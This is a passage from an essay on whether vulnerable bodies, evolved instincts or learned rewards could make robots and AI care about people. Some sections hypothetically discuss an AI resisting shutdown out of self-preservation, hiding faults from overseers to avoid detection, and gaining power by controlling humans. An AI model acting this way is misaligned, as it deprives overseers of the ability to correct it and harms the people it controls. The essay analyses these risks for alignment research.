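Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, focus on empathy in their 2023 article. They criticise existing work for teaching machines to recognise feelings or perform sympathy, but not to feel. Crable's University of Southern California article, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, compares such machines to sociopaths, who also learn how to react to other people's emotions without feeling any concern. Damasio tells Crable that an empathic machine would have to plan and act as if harm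 to others were happening to itself.

The comparison with sociopaths is a problem for the idea that vulnerability leads to care. Human sociopaths have vulnerable bodies and live in human societies, and Crable notes that they fear repercussions for themselves. They seem to follow the rule "feel good" without the rule "feel empathy", so empathy must require more than a body that can be hurt. The comparison also doesn't show that a machine without feelings would behave like a sociopath. A person without empathy often does harm for personal gain. A machine with no interests of its own would lack that motive, although it could still do harm by mistake or while pursuing a task.

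Crable describes one way to link a machine's needs to its values. Programmers would have the machine treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them balanced. Actions the programmers don't want would upset the balance, and good actions would restore it. The design might work, but the programmers still have to specify which actions are unwanted, so the health variables are in effect a reward function. A more principled version is homeostatic coupling, in which an agent treats another agent's bodily need as part of its own. Researchers have tried this with simulated agents.

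If these machines came to feel anything, they might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a call to suspend research into artificial consciousness until 2050 because of this risk. It also describes a more hopeful suggestion, that a conscious machine might limit its suffering through states like those Buddhist meditators aim for.

### From mortality to care

Some of the same researchers have since tried to derive care from vulnerability itself, without adding empathy as a separate rule. Their fuller argument runs roughly as follows:

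1. An agent with a body is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even its policy.
2. Unless it does something about this, it drifts towards states in which it can no longer act.
3. It therefore needs a homeostatic drive to keep itself going.
4. To keep going for a long time, it must also protect its ability to deal with whatever comes next, which means maximising its empowerment.
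5. Other agents affect its future, so it must model them, and it can reuse its model of its own body to do so.
6. Agents can often achieve more together, so empowering others can become part of looking after oneself.

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, or in other words the most information that the actions could carry about those readings. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in situation *s* is

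$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where *A* is the action, *S′* is what the agent senses afterwards and *p(a)* is the probability of choosing each action. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about *A* by observing *S′*. If the agent can reliably bring about *n* outcomes and tell them apart, its empowerment is log₂ *n*.

A robot in a hallway with four open doors can reach four distinguishable rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors are locked, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the robot is dead, every choice has the same outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment is also 0 if the wheels turn at random, because the robot's choices then don't affect where it ends up. The same is true if its sensors fail, because it can't tell one room from another. Empowerment is therefore a natural measure for a vulnerable agent, since damage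 to the agent's sensors or motors tends to reduce it.

The measure concerns what an agent could do. *Empowerment* stresses that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum differ from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves. Such an agent would go to the hallway because of its four doors and might never enter a room. Its designer also has to decide which parts of the future count, and the definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a term that selects what the agent seeks to control. The designer could choose influence over the robot's own position or over where people in the house can go, and a household would care a great deal about which.

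Two steps in the argument are weaker than they look. A machine can need something to keep going without having any drive to get it, and most machines simply stop when their batteries run out. Someone has to build the drive in, or some process of selection has to favour it. The step from survival to empowerment holds best in a changeable world, where spare options help if one way of surviving fails. In a quiet house with a reliable power supply, a robot might last longest by sitting on its charger, where it can do very little.

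The idea that an agent can use its own body to understand others is more promising. Supporters cite brain imaging in which people who watch or anticipate another person's emotion show activity in some of the regions involved in their own. Similarly, a robot with a damaged wheel might find it easier to predict what someone with a sprained ankle can't do. But an agent can understand another's needs without caring about them, and a torturer uses the same knowledge to cause pain. To conclude that the agent would also care, the argument has to assume that helping others is the best way for an agent to preserve its own future.

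### Gaining power by controlling others

The robot can also become more empowered by controlling people rather than helping them. Suppose it can bring about four outcomes by itself, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, and a person in the house can run one of four errands. If the person always obeys, the robot can combine each of its four actions with each of the four errands, for 16 outcomes and 4 bits. The person has 0 bits, because the robot's orders determine what happens. If the person starts refusing some orders, the robot's empowerment falls.

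Supporters of the argument accept that an agent which compels another may gain empowerment while the other loses it. But they argue that social behaviour will depend heavily on the environment and on what kinds of bodies the other agents have. Where agents gain by pooling resources and sharing information, cooperation may emerge without anyone programming it. They present the framework as a research programme and want to find out, among other things, whether care is a good solution for an empowerment-seeking agent.

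This reply is reasonable, but it removes much of the argument's appeal, because cooperation now depends on the balance of power as well as on having a vulnerable body. A fragile robot that relies on its owner for repairs has good reason to keep the owner healthy and willing to help, but a strong robot that can get repairs by force has less reason, although it is just as mortal. The argument also treats whatever an agent reliably controls as part of the agent, so empowering others can extend the self to include them. People sometimes describe those they love as part of themselves, but a jailer also has very reliable control over a prisoner, so the same criterion would count the prisoner as part of the jailer.

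A designer could avoid the problem by scoring the robot on the person's empowerment instead of its own. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a human's empowerment given the robot's policy, so the robot's behaviour counts as part of the person's surroundings. A robot that locked the person in a room would lower that score, and one that helped them up from the floor would probably raise it. The definition doesn't require the robot to be vulnerable, though, so its concern for people would come from the score rather than from shared dangers.

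### Surviving and being switched off

A need to survive also gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown. Bostrom argues that most agents with goals for the future have some reason to preserve themselves, because they can usually do more for those goals if they still exist. That reason can disappear, since survival is only a means to the agent's goals. A program that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, and some machines may not value survival for its own sake. A vulnerable robot would also have a survival drive, which Heylighen was glad present AI lacks. A robot built to keep itself going has a reason to avoid being switched off regardless of what happens to its tasks.

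Crable also argues that threatening a machine with total shutdown if it breaks moral rules might only give it an incentive to avoid detection. That seems right, and the incentive would be stronger for a machine designed to care about its own survival. A household robot of this kind might learn to hide a faulty arm from a technician who would otherwise take the robot away.

An experiment by Shkolnikov shows how survival can favour behaviour that a designer did not intend. Simple controllers, each with twenty adjustable numbers, took turns steering a simulated body around a virtual dish. A controller's remaining lifetime ran down twenty times more slowly near food, and when it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. No controller received a reward for approaching food. In the first version of the dish, the winning controllers ignored their sensors and pushed constantly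 backwards. The pushing kept the body too slow to change its heading and, together with a weak built-in pull towards the food, left it just inside the region where lifetimes ran down slowly. A controller that steered by its sensors would have done better, but selection settled on constant pushing. Shkolnikov warns that persistent drives could likewise make bad behaviour persist from one task to the next. He favours giving machines such drives but wants authority and hard constraints to stay outside them.

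Man and Damasio again answer this kind of worry with empathy, which would make harm to people count against the robot's own wellbeing. This could well stop a robot from injuring someone to save itself, but it is less clear that empathy would make the robot accept being turned off. An owner who wants to turn a robot off, or sell it, is usually not in pain, so a robot that responds to bodily distress might have nothing to respond to. Designers could instead build the robot so that it doesn't try to avoid shutdown, much as people don't usually dread falling asleep. That seems worth trying, but the designers would then be deciding which dangers matter to the robot, and shared vulnerability would no longer explain why it accepts correction.

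### Care as a means and care as an end

An agent may care about someone as a means, because looking after them serves another of its goals, or as an end, because their welfare matters to it whether or not it gets anything in return. For example, a robot may help a person lying hurt on the kitchen floor because that person pays for its repairs, or because the person is hurt. Its behavior would look the same from across the room in both cases.

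Caring about people because they are useful and caring about them for their own sake would lead to different behavior once a person is no longer useful. The robot that cares about its repairs has no reason to help a visitor who will never come back, and it has a reason to neglect its owner once the owner's son takes over the bills. Cruz's conditions lead most directly to this conditional care, and so does the argument from mortality to empowerment, at least as long as others matter because they widen the agent's own options. Conditional care is still worth having, since a good deal of human cooperation probably depends on it. But it is most reliable between agents that continue to need each other, and people want care robots for those who are ill, confused or dying and have little to offer in exchange.

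Homeostatic coupling can make another's need matter directly to an agent, which comes closer to care as an end, but only because a designer has built that need into the agent's own. Bostrom mentions another way an agent could come to value something as an end. If others can inspect its goals and don't trust it, the agent may lose valuable deals. It then has a reason to make keeping its commitments, which it first valued as a means, one of its final goals, and to let others verify the change. The agent must be able to rewrite its own goals and show them to others, which may well be easier for a program than for anything with a body like ours.

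## What evolution supplies besides a body

People sometimes care about others for their own sake. A parent who gets up for a crying baby usually isn't hoping for anything in exchange, and nobody programmed the parent to do it. Evolutionary psychologists trace such care to natural selection, which favours traits that lead to more descendants but seldom gives an animal the goal of having them. In a published conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that this is because a mutation can more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it want descendants and know from birth how rotten food affects their number.

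If human care arose this way, an engineer who copies the human body copies only part of what produced that care. How much is missing depends on whether evolution gave us many specialised social instincts or a few simple signals that learning builds on.

### Why selection can favour helping

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes animals help their relatives will spread. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

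$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose that sharing food leaves an animal with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads. The lost offspring would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, so the helper loses 0.5 copies on average. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and would pass it to half of its young, so three extra offspring add 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 copies, more than the 0.5 lost. For a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, and the cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

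Children are as closely related to a parent as full siblings are to each other, and they need more help. In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that mammals evolved to extend their concern for their own food, warmth and safety to their helpless young, partly through the hormone oxytocin, and later to mates, relatives and friends. A baby's distress then distresses the parent, much as in homeostatic coupling. On this account the body matters, because caring for others grew out of the circuits for looking after oneself. But vulnerable bodies existed long before parental care did, and a sea turtle, which can also starve or bleed to death, still leaves its eggs on the beach.

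Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how helping can spread among unrelated animals. If a favour lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and a returned favour raises it by 3, helping benefits the helper on average when the chance of return is above 1/3. An animal that takes favours and never returns them does better still, so Trivers proposed that natural selection also produced emotions that protect the exchange, including gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats.

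Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason to look for a mental mechanism specialised for catching cheats. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to pick the right cards, E and 7. They do much better at a puzzle with the same logic when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence of a built-in cheater detector. Other psychologists think people are better at reasoning about permissions and obligations of any kind, a skill they could have learned.

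Tooby and Cosmides also argue that people evolved to form coalitions and to punish members who share the gains but not the risks. Coalitions fight each other, so these tendencies support war as well as loyalty, and a robot that had all our evolved tendencies would be human-like but not safe.

A household robot shares no ancestors with the family it works for, so their relatedness, *r*, is 0 and no benefit to the family could satisfy Hamilton's rule. The robot could still care about them, because the rule describes which traits spread by selection, and a designer can install a trait that selection would never have spread.

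### Cooperative morals in sixty societies

If these pressures shaped everyone, people everywhere should approve of the same kinds of cooperation. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages about whether seven behaviours were good or bad: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft as a show of dominance.

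Part of this impressive agreement comes from asking about each behaviour separately. Few people anywhere would call bravery bad, but people disagree much more about what to do when helping a brother means cheating a neighbour. The accounts also depend on what ethnographers chose to write down, and they record what people praised, which may differ from what people did. Helping one's group also counts as cooperation, even if the group is raiding another.

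The study also can't separate the effects of bodies from those of instincts. People in all 60 societies have human bodies, human instincts and similar problems to solve, and only their cultures and surroundings differ. The result fits the view that evolution gave us moral sentiments as well as it fits Cruz's view that anyone who has to share and cooperate will arrive at something similar.

### Values in the rest of the body

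Supporters of embodiment can also draw on the evolutionary account. Human bodies need food, break easily and start out helpless, and our sentiments evolved partly to deal with these problems, so a machine with the same problems might develop similar sentiments. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in 2022 and argued that the body itself carries values. In his view, if we can say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house warm, then every process that regulates blood sugar or temperature has a goal too. The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight, and people are unaware of most of what the rest of the body does, such as fighting off early cancers.

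What a person wants can conflict with what their body needs. In one of Miller's examples, a teenager with anorexia thinks she shouldn't eat today, while her body signals that she may soon die if she doesn't.

Miller is right that a machine that looks after people must take such facts into account. A robot sparring with a jujitsu student must know how much pressure her elbow can take, even if she has asked for a hard fight. But Miller, like the enactivists, describes what is good for a body, and the teenager's choices are based on something else. A robot could also learn about elbows without having a body that includes them. Miller himself warns that a hostile machine could use the same knowledge to injure people more precisely.

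His argument even counts against the hope that having a body would give a robot our values, since, as Heylighen observed, a robot's body has nothing like our hormones and tissues. The technology researcher Eric Drexler makes the point more generally. Animals descend from individuals that had to stay alive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. Drexler is arguing against the assumption that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, so his point applies to our ruthlessness as much as to our kindness.

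### The detached lever

In 2008 Yudkowsky criticised plans to create a kind AI by giving it kind parents, and called the mistake the "detached lever fallacy". The name comes from a science fiction story in which a captain pries the control lever off a captured alien ship that can dematerialise. He takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it, and Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing likewise depends on inherited machinery. He says we notice the upbringing because it varies from child to child, and overlook the machinery because nearly every child has it.

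His other analogy is an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. It needs everything that an animal with permanently thick fur needs, plus a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to fur growth, so responding to the environment takes more inherited machinery than having the trait all the time. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly has more built in than one who would be kind regardless. A robot without that machinery would not become kind in a loving home.

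Children also do more than copy the people around them. When those people speak a makeshift mixture of languages, children turn it into a creole with a full grammar. In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky says children assemble human morality from an inherited "parts list". He thinks the Soviet attempt to raise a new, selfless kind of person failed because the necessary parts weren't on the list.

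In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Alexander also proposes a simpler explanation. A five-year-old who wants a cookie could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they'll get caught, so the second rule keeps failing, and the child settles on the first and never revises it. This requires no moral instinct, only that the child learns the rule before becoming good at judging the risk. Yudkowsky answers with the Soviet failure and the cheater-detection experiments, but neither is conclusive, because Soviet upbringing was not a controlled experiment and being good at spotting cheats doesn't make anyone reluctant to cheat. If Alexander is right, a robot that could tell from the start whether anyone was watching would probably learn the wrong rule.

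### Instincts plus experience

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes turns this criticism into a proposal. He divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex, which acquires concepts from experience, and a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains our innate drives. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he describes these drives as a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Programmers who built an AI this way could give it any reward function they liked. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes predicts that the wrong one would leave the AI "callously indifferent to human welfare" and says that nobody yet knows the right one.

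In a part of the series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes reduces his proposal to a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

$$\text{innate social instincts} + \text{life experience} = \text{prosocial goals and values}$$

Both ingredients have to be of the right kind. A loving family can supply the experience, but it can't supply the instincts.

It is hard to explain how the two systems connect. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. It stings because people have an innate desire for others to like and admire them. But you learned your concepts of Rita and of politics during your life, so your genes could not have specified which brain cells would represent them. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches some possible solutions. In the simplest, which concerns goslings, a crude inherited detector picks out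 something that looks roughly like a mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and the learning system stores its appearance. The gosling then follows that object, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box.

Byrnes suggests that our feelings about other people rely on an echo of our own experience. You have learned to cringe when something is about to hit your stomach. Seeing another person take a punch activates some of the same concepts, so you cringe faintly, and the steering system can react to that. The reaction can be unkind, as in schadenfreude, where a sign of someone else's pain makes you feel good, or envy, where a sign of their happiness makes you feel bad. In ordinary empathy, the echo is strong and lasts long enough to become your own feeling, which gives you a reason to help, or sometimes to look away.

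A robot that couldn't be hurt would have no cringe of its own to echo when it saw somebody fall. But the body supplies only the echo. The innate reaction, which someone has to build, determines whether the robot helps the person or enjoys the sight. Byrnes would leave out cruel reactions if possible. He thinks the circuits for schadenfreude and compassion can be separated, but he expects side effects from changing them.

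Byrnes also doubts that most of the life experience has to be bodily. He thinks people learn social behaviour mainly by watching others, and he cites anthropological work finding that explicit teaching is rare in most cultures. He adds that an AI running a thousand times faster than a brain could go through twenty years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to spend thousands of hours playing with a human family in real time. It might instead watch sped-up videos, with labels showing which characters to admire, and have a little direct interaction at the end. Byrnes says this is speculation and that he doesn't know whether it would work.

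David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues proposed a similar combination in 2017. They wanted to copy the basic drives that make people seek each other's company, then raise the AI in a human family. They thought such drives might be essential to its intelligence as well as its friendliness. Jilk's and Herd's views have since diverged. Jilk's *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* still recommends raising an AI much like a child, in a caring environment. Herd's *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025) keeps much of the 2017 reasoning but rejects its optimistic conclusions. Herd expects our social instincts to be hard to copy and doubts that they would be enough, because people behave well partly thanks to the society around them, and an AI would not be in the same position.

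### Simple signals and learned values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory gives supporters of embodiment a good reply, because it requires much less to be inherited. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person tends to favour plans that involve friends. Pope and Turner call such a learned tendency a shard, and think human values consist of shards.

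Turner argues that genes could hardly locate learned concepts such as death, cheating or family in the brain. Similarly, nobody can write a program in advance that will find the concept "tree" inside a neural network, because nobody can predict where training will put it. But genes can build circuits onto nerves that are always in the same place, such as those from the eyes, so a genome could make sweetness or a cute face rewarding. People blind from birth develop a very different brain layout, yet they still care about others. Turner infers that such care probably doesn't depend on an inherited circuit that detects the concept of a person in a fixed spot.

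*Shard Theory: An Overview* treats learned values as the product of hardwired reward circuitry and the environment. The body plays a large part in both, since its sensors trigger the rewards and it limits what a child can reach, eat and do. If shard theory is right, a designer could provide a few bodily signals and leave the rest to learning, without building in a long list of social instincts.

Yudkowsky's own arithmetic partly supports this. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, which comes to 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, leaving 7.5 megabytes for an organ with 100 trillion connections. The guesses are rough, but most of the detail in an adult's values must come from outside the genome. Still, 7.5 megabytes could hold the text of several long novels, so the genome has plenty of room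 for instincts.

In August 2022, Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting learned concepts at 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to choose which parts of an artificial network learn particular things. Byrnes's gosling example suggests that genes could also avoid the problem of locating the concept of a mother by training a detector for her at the right moment.

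Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) objects to shard theory because behaviour genetics finds that genetic differences account for part of the variation in people's values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because genes may simply affect how well parts of the brain learn. Mathematical ability is also heritable, yet Turner doubts that anyone has inherited circuits for mathematics. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* makes a better objection, drawn from cognitive science. It accepts that learning depends heavily on context but argues that people also direct their attention from the top down, as when a student makes herself concentrate on a lecture. Shard theory does little to explain how a goal like hers guides learning.

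### A child with a dog's rewards

The discussion of that essay includes a thought experiment about a human with a dog's brain. A more useful version changes only the reward signals, so that a child with a human body, a human cortex and an ordinary family finds rewarding whatever a dog finds rewarding. In the notation of the ideal test, this changes *R* but not *B* or *L*.

A defender of shard theory expects a human child with a dog's reward system to develop different values. Dogs have a different ideal diet and a better sense of smell, so the child would become attached to different foods. Its later values about healthy eating would be more like ours, because it would have a human body to keep healthy. Changing the rest of the brain instead would also affect the child's values. A child with human rewards but a dog's abilities might never learn to read, and so never come to value reading.

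Caring about people is a harder case than food, and dogs are a poor test of it because breeders selected them to respond to us. A lizard's rewards would make a better test. If a lizard gets nothing from company, a child with its rewards would have few early experiences from which a friendship shard could grow, and shard theory would predict a rather cold adult. Yudkowsky would presumably expect the same for his own reasons. Both sides therefore agree that a human body and a loving home can't make up for the wrong reward signals, but they disagree about how many signals are needed and how complicated they must be.

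### A robot raised in a family

Suppose a family raises a robot with a soft, child-sized body for ten years, and its only built-in reward is for staying charged. On Yudkowsky's view, it would learn how the family works and use that knowledge to stay charged. Byrnes would add that any good manners it picked up might not last, because he expects an AI that keeps learning to settle into whatever suits its drives and circumstances, as children often do after they leave home. Both compare the plan to raising another species, and Byrnes mentions wolves and chimpanzees that attacked the people who had raised them lovingly.

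Shard theory allows a more hopeful outcome. If the daughter usually plugs the robot in, its rewards would strengthen whatever it was doing when they came, including seeking her out. The robot might keep seeking her out after the family buys an automatic charger, because past rewards formed the habit and it doesn't reassess how useful she is. It would then be attached to someone who was no longer useful to it. But further learning could gradually remove this attachment, and the robot could enjoy her company without wanting her to be well.

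Shard theory and Byrnes's account differ most in their predictions for a robot with a few simple social signals, such as rewards for smiles and gentle touch and a penalty for injury. Shard theory implies that a childhood among people could turn these signals into something like friendship. Byrnes's account suggests that the robot's values would have gaps, because none of these signals would make it care when somebody out of sight is unhappy, and a photograph of a smile might earn the same reward as a real one. He would expect better results from a fuller set of human social instincts, even if the robot learned mostly from videos. He offers no guarantee, though, since such a machine would still differ from any human.

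*A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* describes a plan between these two, in which a robot acquires different prosocial abilities one after another as it develops. In a simulation, what an agent had learned for one prosocial behaviour carried over to another. Shard theory depends on this kind of transfer, because a few simple rewards have to produce concern that covers many situations. To decide between the two sides, researchers could give identical robots either the short list of signals or the fuller set of instincts, raise them in similar families, and see which robots helped a stranger even when helping left them worse off.

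## Experiments with developmental robots and self-maintaining agents

Researchers disagree about how much to build into a robot before raising it, and roboticists have been building small versions of such robots since the 1990s. In this field, called developmental robotics, researchers try to get a robot to acquire abilities in stages, as infants do, through its own movements and contact with people. Most of them wanted to understand or reproduce intelligence, and few set out to study values. Their robots are still useful evidence because the designers specify what they built in, so readers can see what was left for the robot to learn.

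### A human-shaped body for Cog

Rodney Brooks's group at MIT planned the humanoid robot Cog in 1993. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Stein expected it to learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences and moving on to increasingly abstract tasks. According to *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995), by a member of the team, the group chose a human shape because they believed that nothing could have human-like intelligence without a similar body and similar formative experiences. Brooks also told MIT News, "We don't want our robots to be aliens." He wanted a robot that people could deal with.

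*Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) adds some practical reasons. Gravity and friction act on a real robot automatically, whereas a simulation has to compute them. People also find it easier to interact naturally with something shaped like a person. Caregivers make learning much easier for an infant by removing distractions and pointing out what is important, and the researchers wanted people to do the same for their robot. This suggests that a body could affect values indirectly. People would treat a childlike robot differently from a forklift, so the two would have different experiences to learn from even with the same reward function.

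Cog, a robot with a torso, a head and two arms, learned to move its eyes to a target, then reused what it had learned to point at the target with its arm. It also used vision to learn where sounds came from. Its body also helped coordinate its arms without any learning. A separate oscillator drove each joint, and the two arms were uncoordinated until they held a slinky between them, which brought their movements into step.

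These are all skills. Brooks and colleagues say they still had to work out which drives, motivations and emotions a robot would need to communicate with people. Cog therefore gives no evidence about whether a human-shaped body leads to human-like values.

### Built-in tastes in the Darwin robots

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman gave his robots motivation from the start. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin VII, a wheeled robot with a camera, microphones and a gripper that served as its sense of taste by measuring how well a block conducted electricity. A computer cluster simulated its brain of about 20,000 neuronal units and controlled the robot by radio.

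The builders gave Darwin VII one reflex for accepting a block, another for rejecting it, and a value system, a part of the simulated brain that guides learning by signaling when something good or bad has happened. High conductance tasted good and low conductance tasted bad. The builders chose arbitrarily to make striped blocks conduct well and blocks with blobs conduct poorly.

At first the robot reacted to a block only after tasting it. After about ten encounters it could react by sight, and more than 90% of the time it gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the others. This preference came from the robot's built-in taste and the choice of blocks, as nobody had programmed it to approach stripes. The researchers could also have the robot learn the opposite preference by swapping the two patterns.

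Edelman points out that an identical robot with a different history would develop a different pattern of brain activity in response to a striped block. Presumably it would still approach the block. Experience thus shaped how the robot recognised things, while the value system determined which of them it approached.

A later robot, Darwin X, learned to find a hidden platform in a walled enclosure. The task copies a test in which rats swim through milky water to find a platform to rest on. Rats have an obvious reason to get out of the water, but Darwin X was on a dry floor and had no bodily need for the platform, which only triggered an infrared detector that the builders had connected to the robot's value system. After 8 to 10 trips, the robot went straight to the platform from any starting point. When the researchers removed the platform, the robot searched the area where it had been, as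 a trained rat does. The same searching can therefore come from a bodily need or from a connection the builders made, so it is risky to infer a need from behaviour alone.

In *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo use the light-seeking simulation described earlier to criticise value systems of this kind. They argue that a value signal keeps its meaning only if it is separate from the loop of sensing and acting, and that a signal separated in this way is too rigid to produce new values.

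Darwin VII's value system is rigid in this way. It worked well in a pen full of blocks, but in a kitchen the robot would presumably learn to prefer metal objects such as forks. The criticism seems too strong, though, because a person's fairly rigid liking for sweetness can still lead to a new preference for a particular bakery.

### A robot dog rewarded for learning

A built-in reward can also be much more general than a taste. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat and rewarded it for getting better at predicting what its actions would do. In simplified form, the reward is

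$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{now}}$$

where *e* is the robot's average prediction error in situations of the same kind. If its error about biting a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns 0.2. A toy whose behaviour it can already predict earns nothing, because the error has no room to fall. Random noise earns nothing either, because the error never falls. The researchers could have rewarded surprise instead, but they warn that a robot might then keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

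Besides this reward, the designers built in three movements: turning the head, bashing with a leg, and crouching to bite. Three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot could not walk, and it started with no information about which toy it could bite or which would swing when hit.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the dog began with random actions, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Later it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the one that would swing. Each run took hours, so they used recordings from the robot to build a simulation and ran it 200 times. Every simulated dog went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and 78% went through one of successful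 bashing.

Nobody rewarded biting or bashing specifically, so the behaviour depended less on the designers' choices than it did in Darwin VII. The body also clearly affected the order in which the simulated dogs learned. Most concentrated on biting before bashing, apparently because biting, with three adjustable quantities rather than four, was easier to learn.

But the dog's interest in a toy faded once it could predict what the toy would do, so that interest was not a value in the sense of a stable preference. The dog consistently pursued only learning. Oudeyer and colleagues speculate that a similar drive could draw infants to people at two to four months, when parents make their responses easy to follow, and then to objects a few months later. They don't think curiosity could be a child's only motive. A robot motivated only by curiosity would attend to a person on the kitchen floor only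 until it stopped learning from them.

### Artificial pain

The roboticist Minoru Asada wants robots to develop something closer to concern. Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, proposes roughly this sequence:

1. Designers give a robot a pain system, and it learns to avoid or relieve its own pain.
2. It develops a mirror system, so that watching someone else activates some of the same circuits as acting itself.
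3. When it sees another agent get hurt, it recalls a similar experience of its own and shares the pain.
4. It learns to relieve the other agent's pain, which is the beginning of morality.

For the second step, Asada draws on a computer model by Yukie Nagai and colleagues. In the model, a young robot with blurry vision cannot tell its own movements from other people's, so it links both to the same motor commands. When its vision improves, it can tell them apart, but the early links remain, so seeing someone else move still activates its own motor system.

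By then, Asada's group had built one part, a soft touch sensor. It has a magnetic disc in silicone rubber above four small coils, and it can distinguish rubbing from a hammer blow by the shape of the force signal. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* describes how the group later connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot built to resemble a child's head, so that it could signal emotions. Asada calls moral behaviour in robots "a story of fantasy" for now.

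The hardest part of the proposal is explaining how shared pain would lead to help. A robot that feels bad when it sees an injured person could call an ambulance, but it could also relieve the feeling by looking away. The human evidence doesn't settle which is more likely. Asada cites a brain-imaging study in which people watched their loved ones in pain, and the brain areas for the unpleasantness of pain responded while those for its location and quality did not. The participants already cared about the person in pain, so the study can't show that sharing pain makes anyone care.

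Asada has also worked on how helping could arise without pain or empathy. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada (2014), in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, note that infants help others without expecting a reward, but also help non-human things, which suggests a motive other than empathy. They propose that a helper predicts what another agent is trying to do and acts to reduce the difference between its prediction and what happens. For example, if someone reaches for a cup and falls short, the robot can make its prediction come true by pushing the cup nearer. In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015), the same researchers contrast this with models in which one agent catches another's emotion.

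*Affordance-based altruistic robotic architecture for human–robot collaboration* describes a related model on an upper-body humanoid robot, and likewise argues that seemingly altruistic behaviour can come from reducing errors. Such a robot would help a burglar open a stiff window as readily as it would help anyone else. It might also leave a person lying on the floor if it predicted that they would stay there. Still, the work suggests that a robot doesn't need to share anyone's distress to show prosocial behaviour, which means behaviour that benefits another agent whatever the motive.

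### Agents that regulate their own energy

It is easier to test the effect of shared distress in a simulation, where a researcher can switch it on and off. Yoshida and Kingson Man, who had earlier proposed feeling machines with Damasio, did this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and more fully in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Their agents learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from keeping an internal quantity near a target. The agent's drive, *D*, measures how far it is from the target, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

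$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

The constant β only sets the scale of the reward.

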